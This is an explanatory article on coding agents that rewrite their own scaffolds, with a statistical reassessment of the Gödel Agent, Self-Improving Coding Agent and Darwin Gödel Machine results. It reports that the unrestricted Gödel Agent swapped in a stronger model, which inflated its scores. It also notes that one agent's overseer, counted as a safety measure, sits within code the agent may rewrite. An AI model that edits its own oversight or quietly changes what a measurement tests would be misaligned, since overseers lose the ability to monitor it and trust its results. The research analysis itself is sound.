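# Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

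## Scaffolds, unchanged models and the idea of a self-rewriting program

A coding agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it read files, change them and run commands until it has finished a programming task. That software is also code, so the agent can rewrite it. Since 2024 several research groups have built agents that do this over many rounds. In each round an agent edits its own code, an automatic test scores the new version, and the next edit starts from one of the versions made so far. The language model stays the same throughout, so any real gain has to come from the code around it.

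That surrounding code is the scaffold, which some papers call a harness. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the control logic that decides what happens next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's numerical parameters and Σ is the scaffold. Training changes θ, while a self-editing agent of the sort just described changes only Σ. Its model is called frozen because θ stays fixed during the experiment.

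### One bug, two tools

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file. Anthropic published a walk-through of what a scaffold adds, using a GitHub bug report from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user had reported that the library's RidgeClassifierCV class rejected an option called store_cv_values. The agent consisted of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prompt, a shell tool that runs commands, and an edit tool that views, creates and changes files.

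The scaffold placed the bug report in the prompt and called the model. The model replied with a request to list the repository's files. The scaffold extracted the request, ran the tool, added the listing to the conversation and called the model again. The model then wrote a short script to reproduce the bug and ran it through the shell, which produced the error the user had described. It edited the library's source code and reran the script to check whether the error was gone. The model stopped after 12 steps, and the project's own tests, which it had never seen, passed.

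Small decisions in the design of tools matter a lot. Anthropic's engineers noticed that the model sometimes got relative file paths wrong after changing directory, so they made the edit tool require absolute paths. The model edits a file by supplying an old string and its replacement. The tool makes the change only if the old string occurs exactly once, and otherwise returns an error so that the model can try again. Each rule prevents a class of failures without making the model more capable.

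With this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such issues. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reached 57.4% with the same model, using a scaffold that uses more computation on each issue and selects among candidate fixes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began their self-modification run with a deliberately plain agent that also had a shell and an editor. It scored 20% with the same model on a subset of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on an easier subset of the benchmark, the older GPT-4's score rose more than tenfold, from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one.

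Comparisons like these mix many differences at once. Lewis (2026) made a cleaner one in *Same Model, Different Harness*, running one open model on 169 tasks under two configurations of a single scaffold. In the control configuration, the transcript of everything the model had read kept growing, and the run ended when the transcript filled the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), even if the fix was half written. The other configuration shortened old tool outputs and intervened when the model repeated itself. With a tight window of 20,480 tokens (word pieces), the control solved 43 tasks and the other configuration solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, they solved nearly the same number. The tight-window gain also appeared with three other models, but on this benchmark it was no longer statistically significant after Lewis grouped the tasks by repository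 and corrected for multiple tests.

Stronger models seem to depend less on the scaffold, but it still affects their scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moves the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The maintainers of SWE-bench run a separate leaderboard on which every model gets the same minimal scaffold, so that the scores compare only the models. The starting scaffold matters a good deal for self-editing agents, because an agent that begins with a poor one can make easy gains, some of which human engineers have already found.

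### A rewrite only after a proof

The idea of a program that improves its own code is much older than language models. Its most exact form is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems rest on formulas that refer to themselves. The machine runs a program p with two parts. One part acts in the world and collects rewards, while the other searches for proofs. The goal at time t is to maximise utility, which in the standard case is the expected sum of all rewards r up to the end of the machine's life at time T:

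u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of p, together with attempted proofs about them. It may execute a rewrite only after it has proved a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(leave the current program running)

The right-hand side of the inequality already includes the utility of every better rewrite the program might find later, because a program left running goes on searching. Proving the inequality therefore means proving that it is not worth waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem from this. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never takes a short-term gain that spoils a larger one, relative to the chosen utility function and axioms. The machine can change every part of p, including the proof searcher.

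The machine starts with axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes its state, what its initial code is, how the environment may respond to its actions, and what counts as reward and cost. Some target theorems would be easy to prove from these axioms. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The gain clearly outweighs the brief time needed to install the change, and the proof need not compute the exact utility of making the change or of continuing without it. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The machine must therefore pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove, as well as those whose proofs need more time or memory than it has.

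Almost every interesting improvement to an agent built on a language model falls into that gap. For example, proving that a code-search tool would help the agent fix more bugs would require axioms about future bug reports and about what the model will write when its prompt mentions the new tool. The model is a definite mathematical function, but nobody knows how to derive such a general statement from billions of parameters, and an experimenter who rents the model over the internet cannot see them. Zhang and colleagues give a practical example of why adding tools may not help: a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. They conclude that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions.

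They instead make the change first, then run the modified agent on benchmark tasks and record its score. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine already relied on observation to a small extent. One of its instructions lets it add an observed fact about its own state as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. But the machine still needs a proof about the future before it acts, and a benchmark score only records how an agent has already performed.

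Relying on test scores instead of proofs has drawbacks. A rewrite can score well by luck. Scores also give no information about rewrites that nobody tried, so a search guided by them can get stuck at a version that every small change makes worse. And a score covers only the tasks in the test, whereas a target theorem covers the effect of a rewrite on all later rewrites. Zhang and colleagues address this last problem by assuming that, because editing one's own code is a coding task, an agent that does better on coding benchmarks should also be better at improving itself. That is plausible, but high scores on fixing other people's bugs do not establish it.

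### Who edits whom

Engineers write most agents by hand, and the agent then stays as they left it. Yin, Wang and colleagues put the alternatives into two short formulas in *Gödel Agent* (2024). Write π for the agent that does the task, r for its score and I for whatever procedure improves it. In one design the improver itself never changes:

π(new) = I(π, r)

In the other, the improver is among the things it rewrites, guided by a stated goal g:

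π(new), I(new) = I(π, I, r, g)

An agent in the role of I, one that edits a scaffold, is a modifier. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes the best-known system with a fixed modifier. The modifier, which runs on GPT-4, reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new design, writes it as a single Python function and twice reviews whether the design is new. The system then tests the function on validation tasks, with up to five repair attempts if the code fails, and adds it to the archive. The experiment on visual logic puzzles ran for 25 rounds and used the cheaper GPT-3.5 to run the new agents. On a set of mathematics problems, the best agent found this way beat the best hand-written design by 14.4 percentage points.

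The modifier has more to draw on in round 25 than in round 1 because the archive grows, but its own code stays the same. If it invents a better way to check an answer, only the agents it writes benefit. For this reason, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, do not call such a system self-improving. Their own agent is both modifier and worker, as are the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine. This design is attractive because improvements can compound. A better editing tool helps with both the benchmark and the next edit to the scaffold. Parts of these systems are still out of the agent's reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, cannot change the rules by which it keeps its archive and picks the next agent to modify.

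A forerunner had closed the loop a year before the Gödel Agent, on a much smaller scale. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program, the improver, that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They defined the improver's own score as the average result it achieves on a set of test problems. With that definition the improver is just another piece of code with a scoring function, and they could feed it to itself:

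improver(t) = improver(t−1) applied to improver(t−1)

GPT-4 came up with known search methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, and wrote them into the improver. On a puzzle that requires finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits, average results rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. An improver evolved on that puzzle also did better than the original on five others. On one of these, a standard logic problem called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop made results worse. Zelikman and colleagues did not try to prove improvement, and they stress that this is not full recursive self-improvement because the model never changes. Their improver handled only small algorithmic puzzles and could not have worked through a repository like scikit-learn's.

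### The two benchmarks and their margin of error

Many of the scores for self-editing coding agents come from SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks is a resolved GitHub issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Its solution is then run against two groups of hidden tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests show whether the bug is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so these show whether anything else has broken. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. In one of the shorter tasks, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that the function now returns that expression.

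"Verified" refers to a screening that OpenAI organised in 2024. It hired 93 developers to inspect 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three people checking each task, and rejected 68.3% of them, mostly for vague descriptions or for tests that would reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the error rate among the remaining tasks at 5–10%, and when OpenAI later audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, it found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of those. OpenAI has since stopped recommending the benchmark for frontier models. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also gives contamination as a reason, because the tasks and their published solutions have ended up in training data. Contamination does less harm to a before-and-after comparison with a frozen model, because both versions of the agent draw on the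 same memorised material, but it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Passing the tests also doesn't mean that a fix is good. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project) written by AI agents, and they would not have merged many of those that passed.

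Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in languages including C++, Rust and Python. The developer of the coding assistant Aider uses the exercises to test it. Most tasks require writing a solution from scratch in a single file, whereas SWE-bench tasks often require edits across several. Zhang and colleagues consider Polyglot less likely to have entered training data. Polyglot's public leaderboard uses pass@2, which lets the agent see the test results once and try again. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1, which is stricter because the agent doesn't see the test results, so their figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

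On both benchmarks the score is a share of tasks solved, and such a share is uncertain in a way that a short formula captures. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of the score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 50 tasks and about 3.5 on 200. The true rate lies within two standard errors roughly 95% of the time, so 50% on 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate from 36% to 64%. Two versions of an agent tested on the same tasks are easier to tell apart than this suggests, since a hard task tends to be hard for both. Choosing the best of many versions makes real improvement harder to detect, because the highest score is partly luck. If 20 identical agents, each with a true rate of 50%, are each tested on their own random 50 tasks, the highest score will be about 63% on average, even though no agent has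 improved.

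## Before-and-after measurements of the Gödel Agent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent

The field's early before-and-after scores come from the Gödel Agent (2024) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025). The Gödel Agent ended at 64% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for plain step-by-step prompting. The Self-Improving Coding Agent went from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both gains are too large to be due to luck alone. But the 28% comes from another group's paper, and a time limit lowered the score of the coding agent's first version.

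### An agent that patches itself in memory

The Gödel Agent is a Python program that edits the copy of itself running in memory and leaves the files on disk unchanged. Python makes this easy because a running program can reassign a function's name to a different function at any time, which is called monkey patching. Python also lets a program look up the functions and variables it currently holds, so the agent can put its own source code into a prompt.

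The program starts with two parts. The policy is the function that answers benchmark questions. At first it uses chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. The learning procedure improves the policy. It has a decision function, which shows a language model the current code, the latest score and the goal and gets back a list of actions, and an action function, which carries them out. Yin and colleagues require four actions:

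- **Inspect** reads the current code of the policy and the learning procedure.
- **Interact** runs the policy on validation questions and returns its score.
- **Update** replaces any of that code with new code.
- **Continue** calls the decision function again, so that the model can choose more actions.

An update can replace the learning procedure as well as the policy, and the new procedure then makes the next edit. In some runs, the agent changed its learning procedure to collect fuller error reports, which every later edit could use.

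Most agents use a loop, but a running loop would keep using its old code after a patch. Yin and colleagues therefore wrote the main function to call itself. Each call looks up the function by name and gets the newest version.

A patch can break the code that does the patching. When an action raises an error, the agent skips the remaining actions on its list and passes the error message to the next step, where the model can try to fix the problem. The starting agent also has tools for thinking before it acts, running code and calling a language model.

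The goal prompt does not mention the benchmark, so the agent has to work out the task from the feedback. Although the agent is free to rewrite everything, the prompt gives it a lot of human advice. It tells the agent to analyse low-scoring examples and to restore an earlier state if a bug persists. It also lists techniques to try, including debate between models and assigning expert roles, both of which are existing hand-written designs.

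### The scores on four question sets

Yin and colleagues tested the Gödel Agent on four benchmarks. MGSM has school mathematics problems in several languages, DROP tests reading comprehension, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. For each benchmark, they ran six independent self-improvement cycles of at most 30 iterations each. The agent got its feedback from 128 validation questions, and the final score came from 800 held-out questions. GPQA is smaller, so they used 32 validation questions and 166 test questions, each answered five times.

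GPT-3.5 answered the questions and the stronger GPT-4o made the edits, so the label "GPT-3.5" in the results refers only to the model that answered. The main comparison is with Meta Agent Search, Hu and colleagues' fixed-modifier system, which also ran for 30 iterations and used GPT-4 as its modifier.

The table gives the scores with 95% intervals. The DROP column shows F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the other columns show percentages of correct answers. The last row shows OpenAI's own measurements of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public testing code.

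| Agent | MGSM | DROP | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought (GPT-3.5) | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 64.2 ± 0.9 | 65.4 ± 3.3 | 29.2 ± 3.1 |
| Meta Agent Search (GPT-3.5) | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |
| Gödel Agent (GPT-3.5) | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 70.9 ± 3.1 | 34.9 ± 3.3 |
| Gödel Agent (unrestricted) | 90.6 ± 2.0 | 90.5 ± 1.8 | 87.9 ± 2.2 | 55.7 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 89.9 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 49.9 |

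The restricted Gödel Agent clearly beats Meta Agent Search only on MGSM, by 10.8 points. On DROP it leads by 1.5 points, and the intervals just touch. On MMLU and GPQA the two systems perform about equally.

The GPQA intervals are probably too narrow as well. A margin of 3.3 points is about right for 830 separate questions, but the test had 166 questions with five answers each, and a model that misses a question once will often miss it again. If the five answers always agreed, the margin would be about 7 points, and the 5.7-point gain over chain-of-thought could also be due to chance.

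The MGSM result has a different problem, because Yin and colleagues took all the baseline scores from Hu and colleagues' paper instead of running those agents again. The policy that the Gödel Agent settled on for MGSM asks GPT-3.5 for five chain-of-thought answers and returns the most common one. Hu and colleagues had tested a hand-written agent that uses the same idea, known as self-consistency, and it scored 28.2%, which is 36 points lower than the Gödel Agent's policy.

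The vote can't explain the gap. The Gödel Agent's prompt also includes instructions to verify each step and return an integer, which may account for much of the gap. The test code could matter too, if it extracts answers differently from the code Hu and colleagues used.

A check by Yin and colleagues suggests that the test code does not explain the whole gain. They made 30 independent attempts with GPT-4o, using the starting policy's prompts and no feedback from earlier attempts. Accuracy on MGSM stayed around 30%, close to the copied baseline of 28.0%, which suggests that the agent did gain roughly 34 points on this benchmark. GPT-4o presumably wrote the policies and GPT-3.5 ran them, since GPT-4o gets about 90% of the questions right when it answers them itself.

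### How the unrestricted version reached 90.6%

In the unrestricted version, the agent could change anything, including which model answered the questions. The policy's code specifies the model, so switching takes one small edit. In some tasks the agent switched to GPT-4o. Yin and colleagues give this as the main reason for the higher scores.

The last two rows of the table support them. On MGSM, the unrestricted agent scored 90.6% and GPT-4o alone scored 89.9%, a gap of 0.7 points. The gap on MMLU is the same. The agent had learned to use a better model, which is useful but has little to do with learning to design scaffolds. Because its edit changed the model along with the scaffold, the result no longer measures what a scaffold can do for a frozen model.

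The unrestricted agent scored about 6 or 7 points higher than GPT-4o alone on DROP and GPQA, so the scaffold may have raised those scores. The comparison is loose because OpenAI tested GPT-4o with different prompts. On DROP, for instance, OpenAI showed the model three worked examples before each question, while Yin and colleagues showed it one.

### A hundred repeated runs

Papers on self-editing agents often report a single run, or a handful. Yin and colleagues repeated the optimisation on MGSM 100 times and counted what went wrong:

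- 4% of the runs ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code.
- 92% had at least one temporary drop in performance.
- 14% finished with a worse score than the starting policy.

Yin and colleagues take these numbers as a sign of robustness, with some justification, since the agent could destroy its own editing code but rarely did, and most runs recovered from bad edits. But about one run in seven left the agent worse than it started, and with 100 runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Users of such a system therefore need to compare the final version with the first on fresh questions. Temporary drops in performance were so common that the stopping point also matters a lot.

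The counts show how often runs fail but not what score a typical run reaches. This makes it harder to interpret the experiment in which Yin and colleagues removed the starting tools one at a time. The MGSM score fell from 64.2% to 49.4% without error handling and to 50.8% without the thinking tool. It fell less without the tool for running code (57.1%) or the one for calling a model (60.4%), which the agent can write for itself. The two large drops make sense, since an agent that can't recover from errors won't keep working through many patches. One unlucky run could easily produce the 3.8-point drop for model calls.

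### The Self-Improving Coding Agent's loop

The Gödel Agent edits parts of itself through special-purpose tools, and nobody tested it on programming. Robeyns and colleagues wanted an ordinary coding agent that would treat its own code as one more repository to work on. Their starting agent could open, close and overwrite files and run shell commands. A main agent handed work to three sub-agents, for coding, general problem solving and reasoning. Most of these agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the reasoning sub-agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini.

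Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Run the newest version on all the benchmarks and store its results in the archive.
2. Pick the version with the best result so far.
3. Run that version with the instruction to read the archive, find an improvement and build it into its own code, which produces the next version.

Picking the best version each time limits the damage from a bad edit. If version 8 does worse than version 6, version 6 makes the next edit. The failed version stays in the archive, where later modifiers can see what it tried.

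One logged round took about ten minutes. A sub-agent compared earlier versions, looked up their best and worst tasks, and queried the reasoning model twice about what to change. The main agent gave the suggestion to a coding sub-agent, which wrote the feature and debugged it until its own tests passed. A second coding sub-agent then tested the feature independently. Its first attempt failed because a command timed out, but a smaller test worked. Other rounds took up to an hour.

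Long unsupervised runs can repeat steps without making progress, so Robeyns and colleagues added an overseer, another language model that runs alongside the agent. Every 30 seconds by default, it reads a condensed log of the sub-agents' calls, messages and tool results, and judges whether the work is progressing. If a sub-agent seems stuck, the overseer can insert a message into its conversation or cancel it. The overseer's prompt requires it to give at least one warning before cancelling a sub-agent, and to explain the cancellation to the agent that started that sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues also count the overseer as a safety measure, although it is part of the code that the agent may rewrite.

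### What counts as the best version

The algorithm ranks versions by a utility that combines the benchmark score with money and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are per problem. Any cost above $10 counts as $10. After 300 seconds the system stops the agent and halves the utility for that problem.

The published averages are enough for a rough calculation, if the four benchmarks get equal weight and the timeout penalty is left out. Version 0, the starting agent, had benchmark scores of 0.82, 0.35, 0.17 and 0.65, an average cost of $1.91 and an average time of 130.2 seconds:

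U(0) ≈ 0.5 × 0.498 + 0.25 × 0.809 + 0.25 × 0.566 ≈ 0.59

Version 14, which has the highest SWE-bench score, comes out only a little higher:

U(14) ≈ 0.5 × 0.620 + 0.25 × 0.780 + 0.25 × 0.610 ≈ 0.66

The difference is small because SWE-bench is one of four benchmarks and the benchmark score makes up half of the utility. A gain of 36 points on SWE-bench therefore adds 0.045 to the utility. An agent would get the same increase if it cost $1.80 less or finished 54 seconds faster per problem.

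The table lists all 16 versions. LiveCodeBench is a set of competition-style programming problems, and the run used 50 of them. Robeyns and colleagues built the other two tests. In one, the agent has to reproduce a given edit to a file, and in the other it has to find where a codebase defines a particular name. The last column is the rough utility, calculated as above.

| Version | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding names | Cost ($) | Time (s) | Utility |
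|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% | 1.91 | 130 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 14% | 62% | 87% | 32% | 1.71 | 124 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 17% | 58% | 92% | 31% | 2.45 | 151 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 22% | 64% | 82% | 33% | 1.84 | 127 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% | 2.70 | 148 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 30% | 59% | 89% | 31% | 2.17 | 135 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 37% | 64% | 96% | 31% | 2.21 | 134 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 33% | 58% | 92% | 35% | 2.15 | 135 | 0.61 |
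| 8 | 27% | 64% | 93% | 33% | 2.03 | 129 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% | 2.03 | 126 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 46% | 66% | 87% | 41% | 1.77 | 107 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 44% | 70% | 89% | 43% | 2.25 | 130 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 44% | 64% | 91% | 38% | 1.58 | 104 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% | 1.66 | 113 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% | 2.20 | 117 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% | 1.70 | 115 | 0.68 |

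Version 4 more than doubled the starting agent's SWE-bench score but had a lower utility, because it was slower, cost more and did worse on LiveCodeBench. Version 14 ranked fourth in utility, behind versions 15, 12 and 10. The loop was optimising a combination of benchmark scores, speed and cost, so the often-quoted 53% on SWE-bench was partly a by-product.

The utilities also change how to read the SWE-bench scores, which go from 44% for version 12 to 27%, 53% and 51% for the next three versions. If the rough utilities are in the right order, neither version 13 nor version 14 became the best so far, so versions 13, 14 and 15 all have the same parent, and the fall and rise in scores don't show a single line of agents getting worse and then recovering. That parent is probably version 12, since version 14's edit speeds up a tool that version 12 introduced.

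### Testing the rise from 17% to 53%

On 50 tasks, a score of 17% has a standard error of 5.3 points, and a score of 53% has a standard error of 7.1 points. If the two measurements were independent, the 36-point difference would have a standard error of 8.8 points and would be about four standard errors from zero.

That formula relies on the central limit theorem, which works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that it usually makes error bars too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. Aitchison is also an author of the Self-Improving Coding Agent paper. The Wilson interval, which behaves better on small samples, puts the starting agent between 9% and 30% and version 14 between 39% and 66%. The intervals don't overlap, so sampling error alone does not explain the rise. (The published percentages are themselves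 slightly odd, since 17% and 53% are not possible shares of 50 tasks. Some tasks may have dropped out of the count, or the scoring may have given partial credit.)

Picking the best of 16 scores is a more serious concern. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If all 16 versions had the same true rate, equal to their average of 34%, the best score would be about 46% and the worst about 22%. The actual scores range from 14% to 53%, and the low ones cluster at the beginning, so the versions did improve.

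The size of the gain is less certain. Versions 9 to 15 average 45%. If those seven were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 54% by luck, almost exactly what version 14 scored. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of luck, because all the versions were tested on the same 50 tasks, so their scores would differ less by chance than independent scores would.

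The remaining variation comes from the same agent trying the same tasks again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured it with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between single runs. Random variation grows as the number of tasks shrinks, so 1.5 points on the benchmark's 500 tasks corresponds to nearly 5 points on 50. With that much variation, the best of seven equally good versions would score about 51%.

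The first four versions average 17.5% on SWE-bench and the last four average 43.75%, a gain of about 26 points. This is still a large gain, and it is a better estimate than 36 points because averaging avoids the problem of picking the best-scoring version.

Reusing tasks can also inflate the averages. Every round used the same 50 tasks, and the modifier could look up which ones earlier versions had failed, so its edits may suit those tasks better than others. Hu and Tang measured this kind of inflation in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions over as many as 20 generations. After 11 or more generations with 64 reused questions, the score on those questions was about 7 points higher than on 600 held-out ones. The gap was about 14 points with 16 reused questions and under 2 with 256. Their models worked on classification and school mathematics, so the 7-point gap is only a rough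 guide to the scale of inflation in a coding agent. Subtracting 7 points would leave the Self-Improving Coding Agent with a gain of around 20 points.

There was no comparable gain on LiveCodeBench. The score rose from 65% to 67% at version 14 and 71% at version 15, but the standard error was almost 7 points, and the score was below 65% for most of the run. A separate run on mathematics and science questions also produced little improvement. The g,ains were in tasks that require navigating a large codebase and editing its files, which depend more on the scaffold.

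### The five-minute limit

Robeyns and colleagues also point out that five minutes is short for a SWE-bench task, and they think the limit made the early scores lower than one would expect from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting agent made this worse because it could edit a file only by rewriting the whole file, which is slow for long files. They add that much of the early improvement came from features that made file editing faster and cheaper, and that SWE-bench scores do not normally depend so much on speed.

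So part of the rise from 17% to 53% consists of tasks that the starting agent might have solved with more time. The improvement is real for anyone who needs answers within five minutes, but it is weaker evidence that the agent learned to fix bugs it could not fix before. Rerunning versions 0 and 14 with a longer limit, such as an hour, would separate gains in speed from gains in ability. If version 0 then scored 40%, most of the original gain would have come from speed.

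Scores from elsewhere suggest this is quite possible. Anthropic's two-tool agent solved 49% of the full benchmark with the same model, and the self-edited agent's 53% on 50 tasks is not statistically different from that. After 15 rounds of self-editing, the agent had reached about the level of a simple scaffold written by people. Getting there on its own from a poor start is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the model can do more than was already known.

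The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists the rise from 17% to 53% without this context, in a table with the results of more than a dozen other systems, many of them on the same benchmark. It warns that evaluation settings differ across papers. In this case, the difference in settings may account for a good part of the result.

The 15 rounds also came from a single run. Robeyns and colleagues observed that early ideas shaped later ones, and a poor first idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to a series of weak variations. They expect this to make results vary from run to run. Yin and colleagues could measure the Gödel Agent's 14% failure rate only because they ran it 100 times, and no such figure exists for the coding agent.

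### What a control would add

A before-and-after comparison can show that the last version of an agent does better than the first if the model stays the same and the test tasks are fresh. The restricted Gödel Agent comes close to meeting both conditions on MGSM. The Self-Improving Coding Agent keeps the same model, but its test tasks are not fresh.

Neither experiment identifies what caused the improvement. For the coding agent, at least four explanations fit the same rise:

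- The agent improved as a modifier, and each better version made better edits.
- An unchanged modifier would have made equally good edits, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already knew how to write a better file editor.
- Choosing the best version each round did most of the work, and the edits themselves were hit and miss.
- A single long session with the same budget would have produced the same tools.

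If the first explanation were right, we might expect the improvements to get larger over time. The rough utility of the best version so far rose by about 0.07 over the first ten rounds and by about 0.01 over the last five. These gains show no sign of compounding, though easy gains come first in most engineering and could hide it.

Telling such explanations apart requires a control, a second run that differs in only one respect. The 30 independent attempts on MGSM come closest. They stayed around 30% while the Gödel Agent climbed, so feedback from earlier attempts, or the chance to build on them, made a difference. But the agent's learning procedure could change throughout, and Yin and colleagues did not run a version in which it stayed fixed, so their comparison cannot separate the value of feedback from the value of self-modification.

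The role of selection also needs a control. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself without seeing a benchmark score. In each round it writes several independent modifications of the same parent, compares their code and combines the ones that fit together. It tests only that the program still runs and that its parts work as intended. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, the agent rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, against 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which does select by score. A gain of 25 points can evidently come from a model's general knowledge of what good agent code looks like. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's rise from 17% to 53% is therefore compatible with benchmark scores having contributed very little.

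## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its two benchmark runs

The Darwin Gödel Machine came out in May 2025, a month after the Self-Improving Coding Agent, and works in much the same way. The main difference is that the Self-Improving Coding Agent always uses the best version so far to make the next edit, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can use any working version in the archive, including a weak one.

In 80 iterations, the score on tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%, about the same as the best human-built open-source agent with the same model. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot gain is smaller but easier to trust, because most of the Polyglot tasks were not used in the search.

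### From a failed task to a new agent

The system starts each iteration by choosing a parent agent from the archive. It then takes a task that the parent failed and asks a separate model, OpenAI's o1, how to improve the agent. The prompt contains the parent's source code, the log of the failed attempt, the issue, the parent's proposed fix, and the hidden tests with their results. o1 summarises the log, lists possible improvements and picks one. It then suggests how to build the improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, as if a user had requested the feature. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time.

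The parent receives the feature request in the same form as a benchmark task, with a repository and a description of the problem, but the repository contains the parent's own code. The parent makes the change, and the edited copy becomes the child.

The child then attempts benchmark tasks under a strict time limit in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer. If it runs and can still edit a codebase, it joins the archive, whatever its score. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run (41 of 80) met this minimal requirement. A broken child wastes some testing but does no lasting damage, since its parent stays in the archive and can produce another.

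The system keeps children that score worse than their parents because some changes help only in combination. An agent that writes three candidate fixes for each bug may do no better than one that writes a single fix, until a later version adds a good way to choose among them. If the system deleted the earlier version, a single edit would have to introduce both features. Zhang and colleagues call such earlier versions stepping stones.

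### What the agent cannot rewrite

The code that Zhang and colleagues released has one file for the outer loop, another for the coding agent, and a folder of tools. The agent can edit itself and its tools but not the outer loop, so the human-written rules for choosing parents and admitting children to the archive stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave self-modification of those rules to future work.

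The step in which o1 writes the feature request is also fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, describes this step as a bottleneck, because the agent can get better at carrying out requests but cannot improve how the system comes up with them. The self-improvement is therefore only partly the agent's own, since the parent writes the code but a different model decides what to build, following a prompt that people designed.

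That prompt also contains a fair amount of engineering advice for o1, including that tools should work on any repository, that the agent already picks suitable tools without being forced to, and that loops with no exit condition can leave the agent stuck. The Polyglot version adds warnings about where certain fields belong in a tool's description, presumably because earlier edits had misplaced them. As with the Gödel Agent and its goal prompt, some of what the system found was close to what its designers had suggested.

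### The odds of becoming a parent

The system draws parents at random, but the odds are far from equal. Each agent gets a weight that depends on its benchmark score and on how many working children it already has, where a working child is one that can still edit code:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

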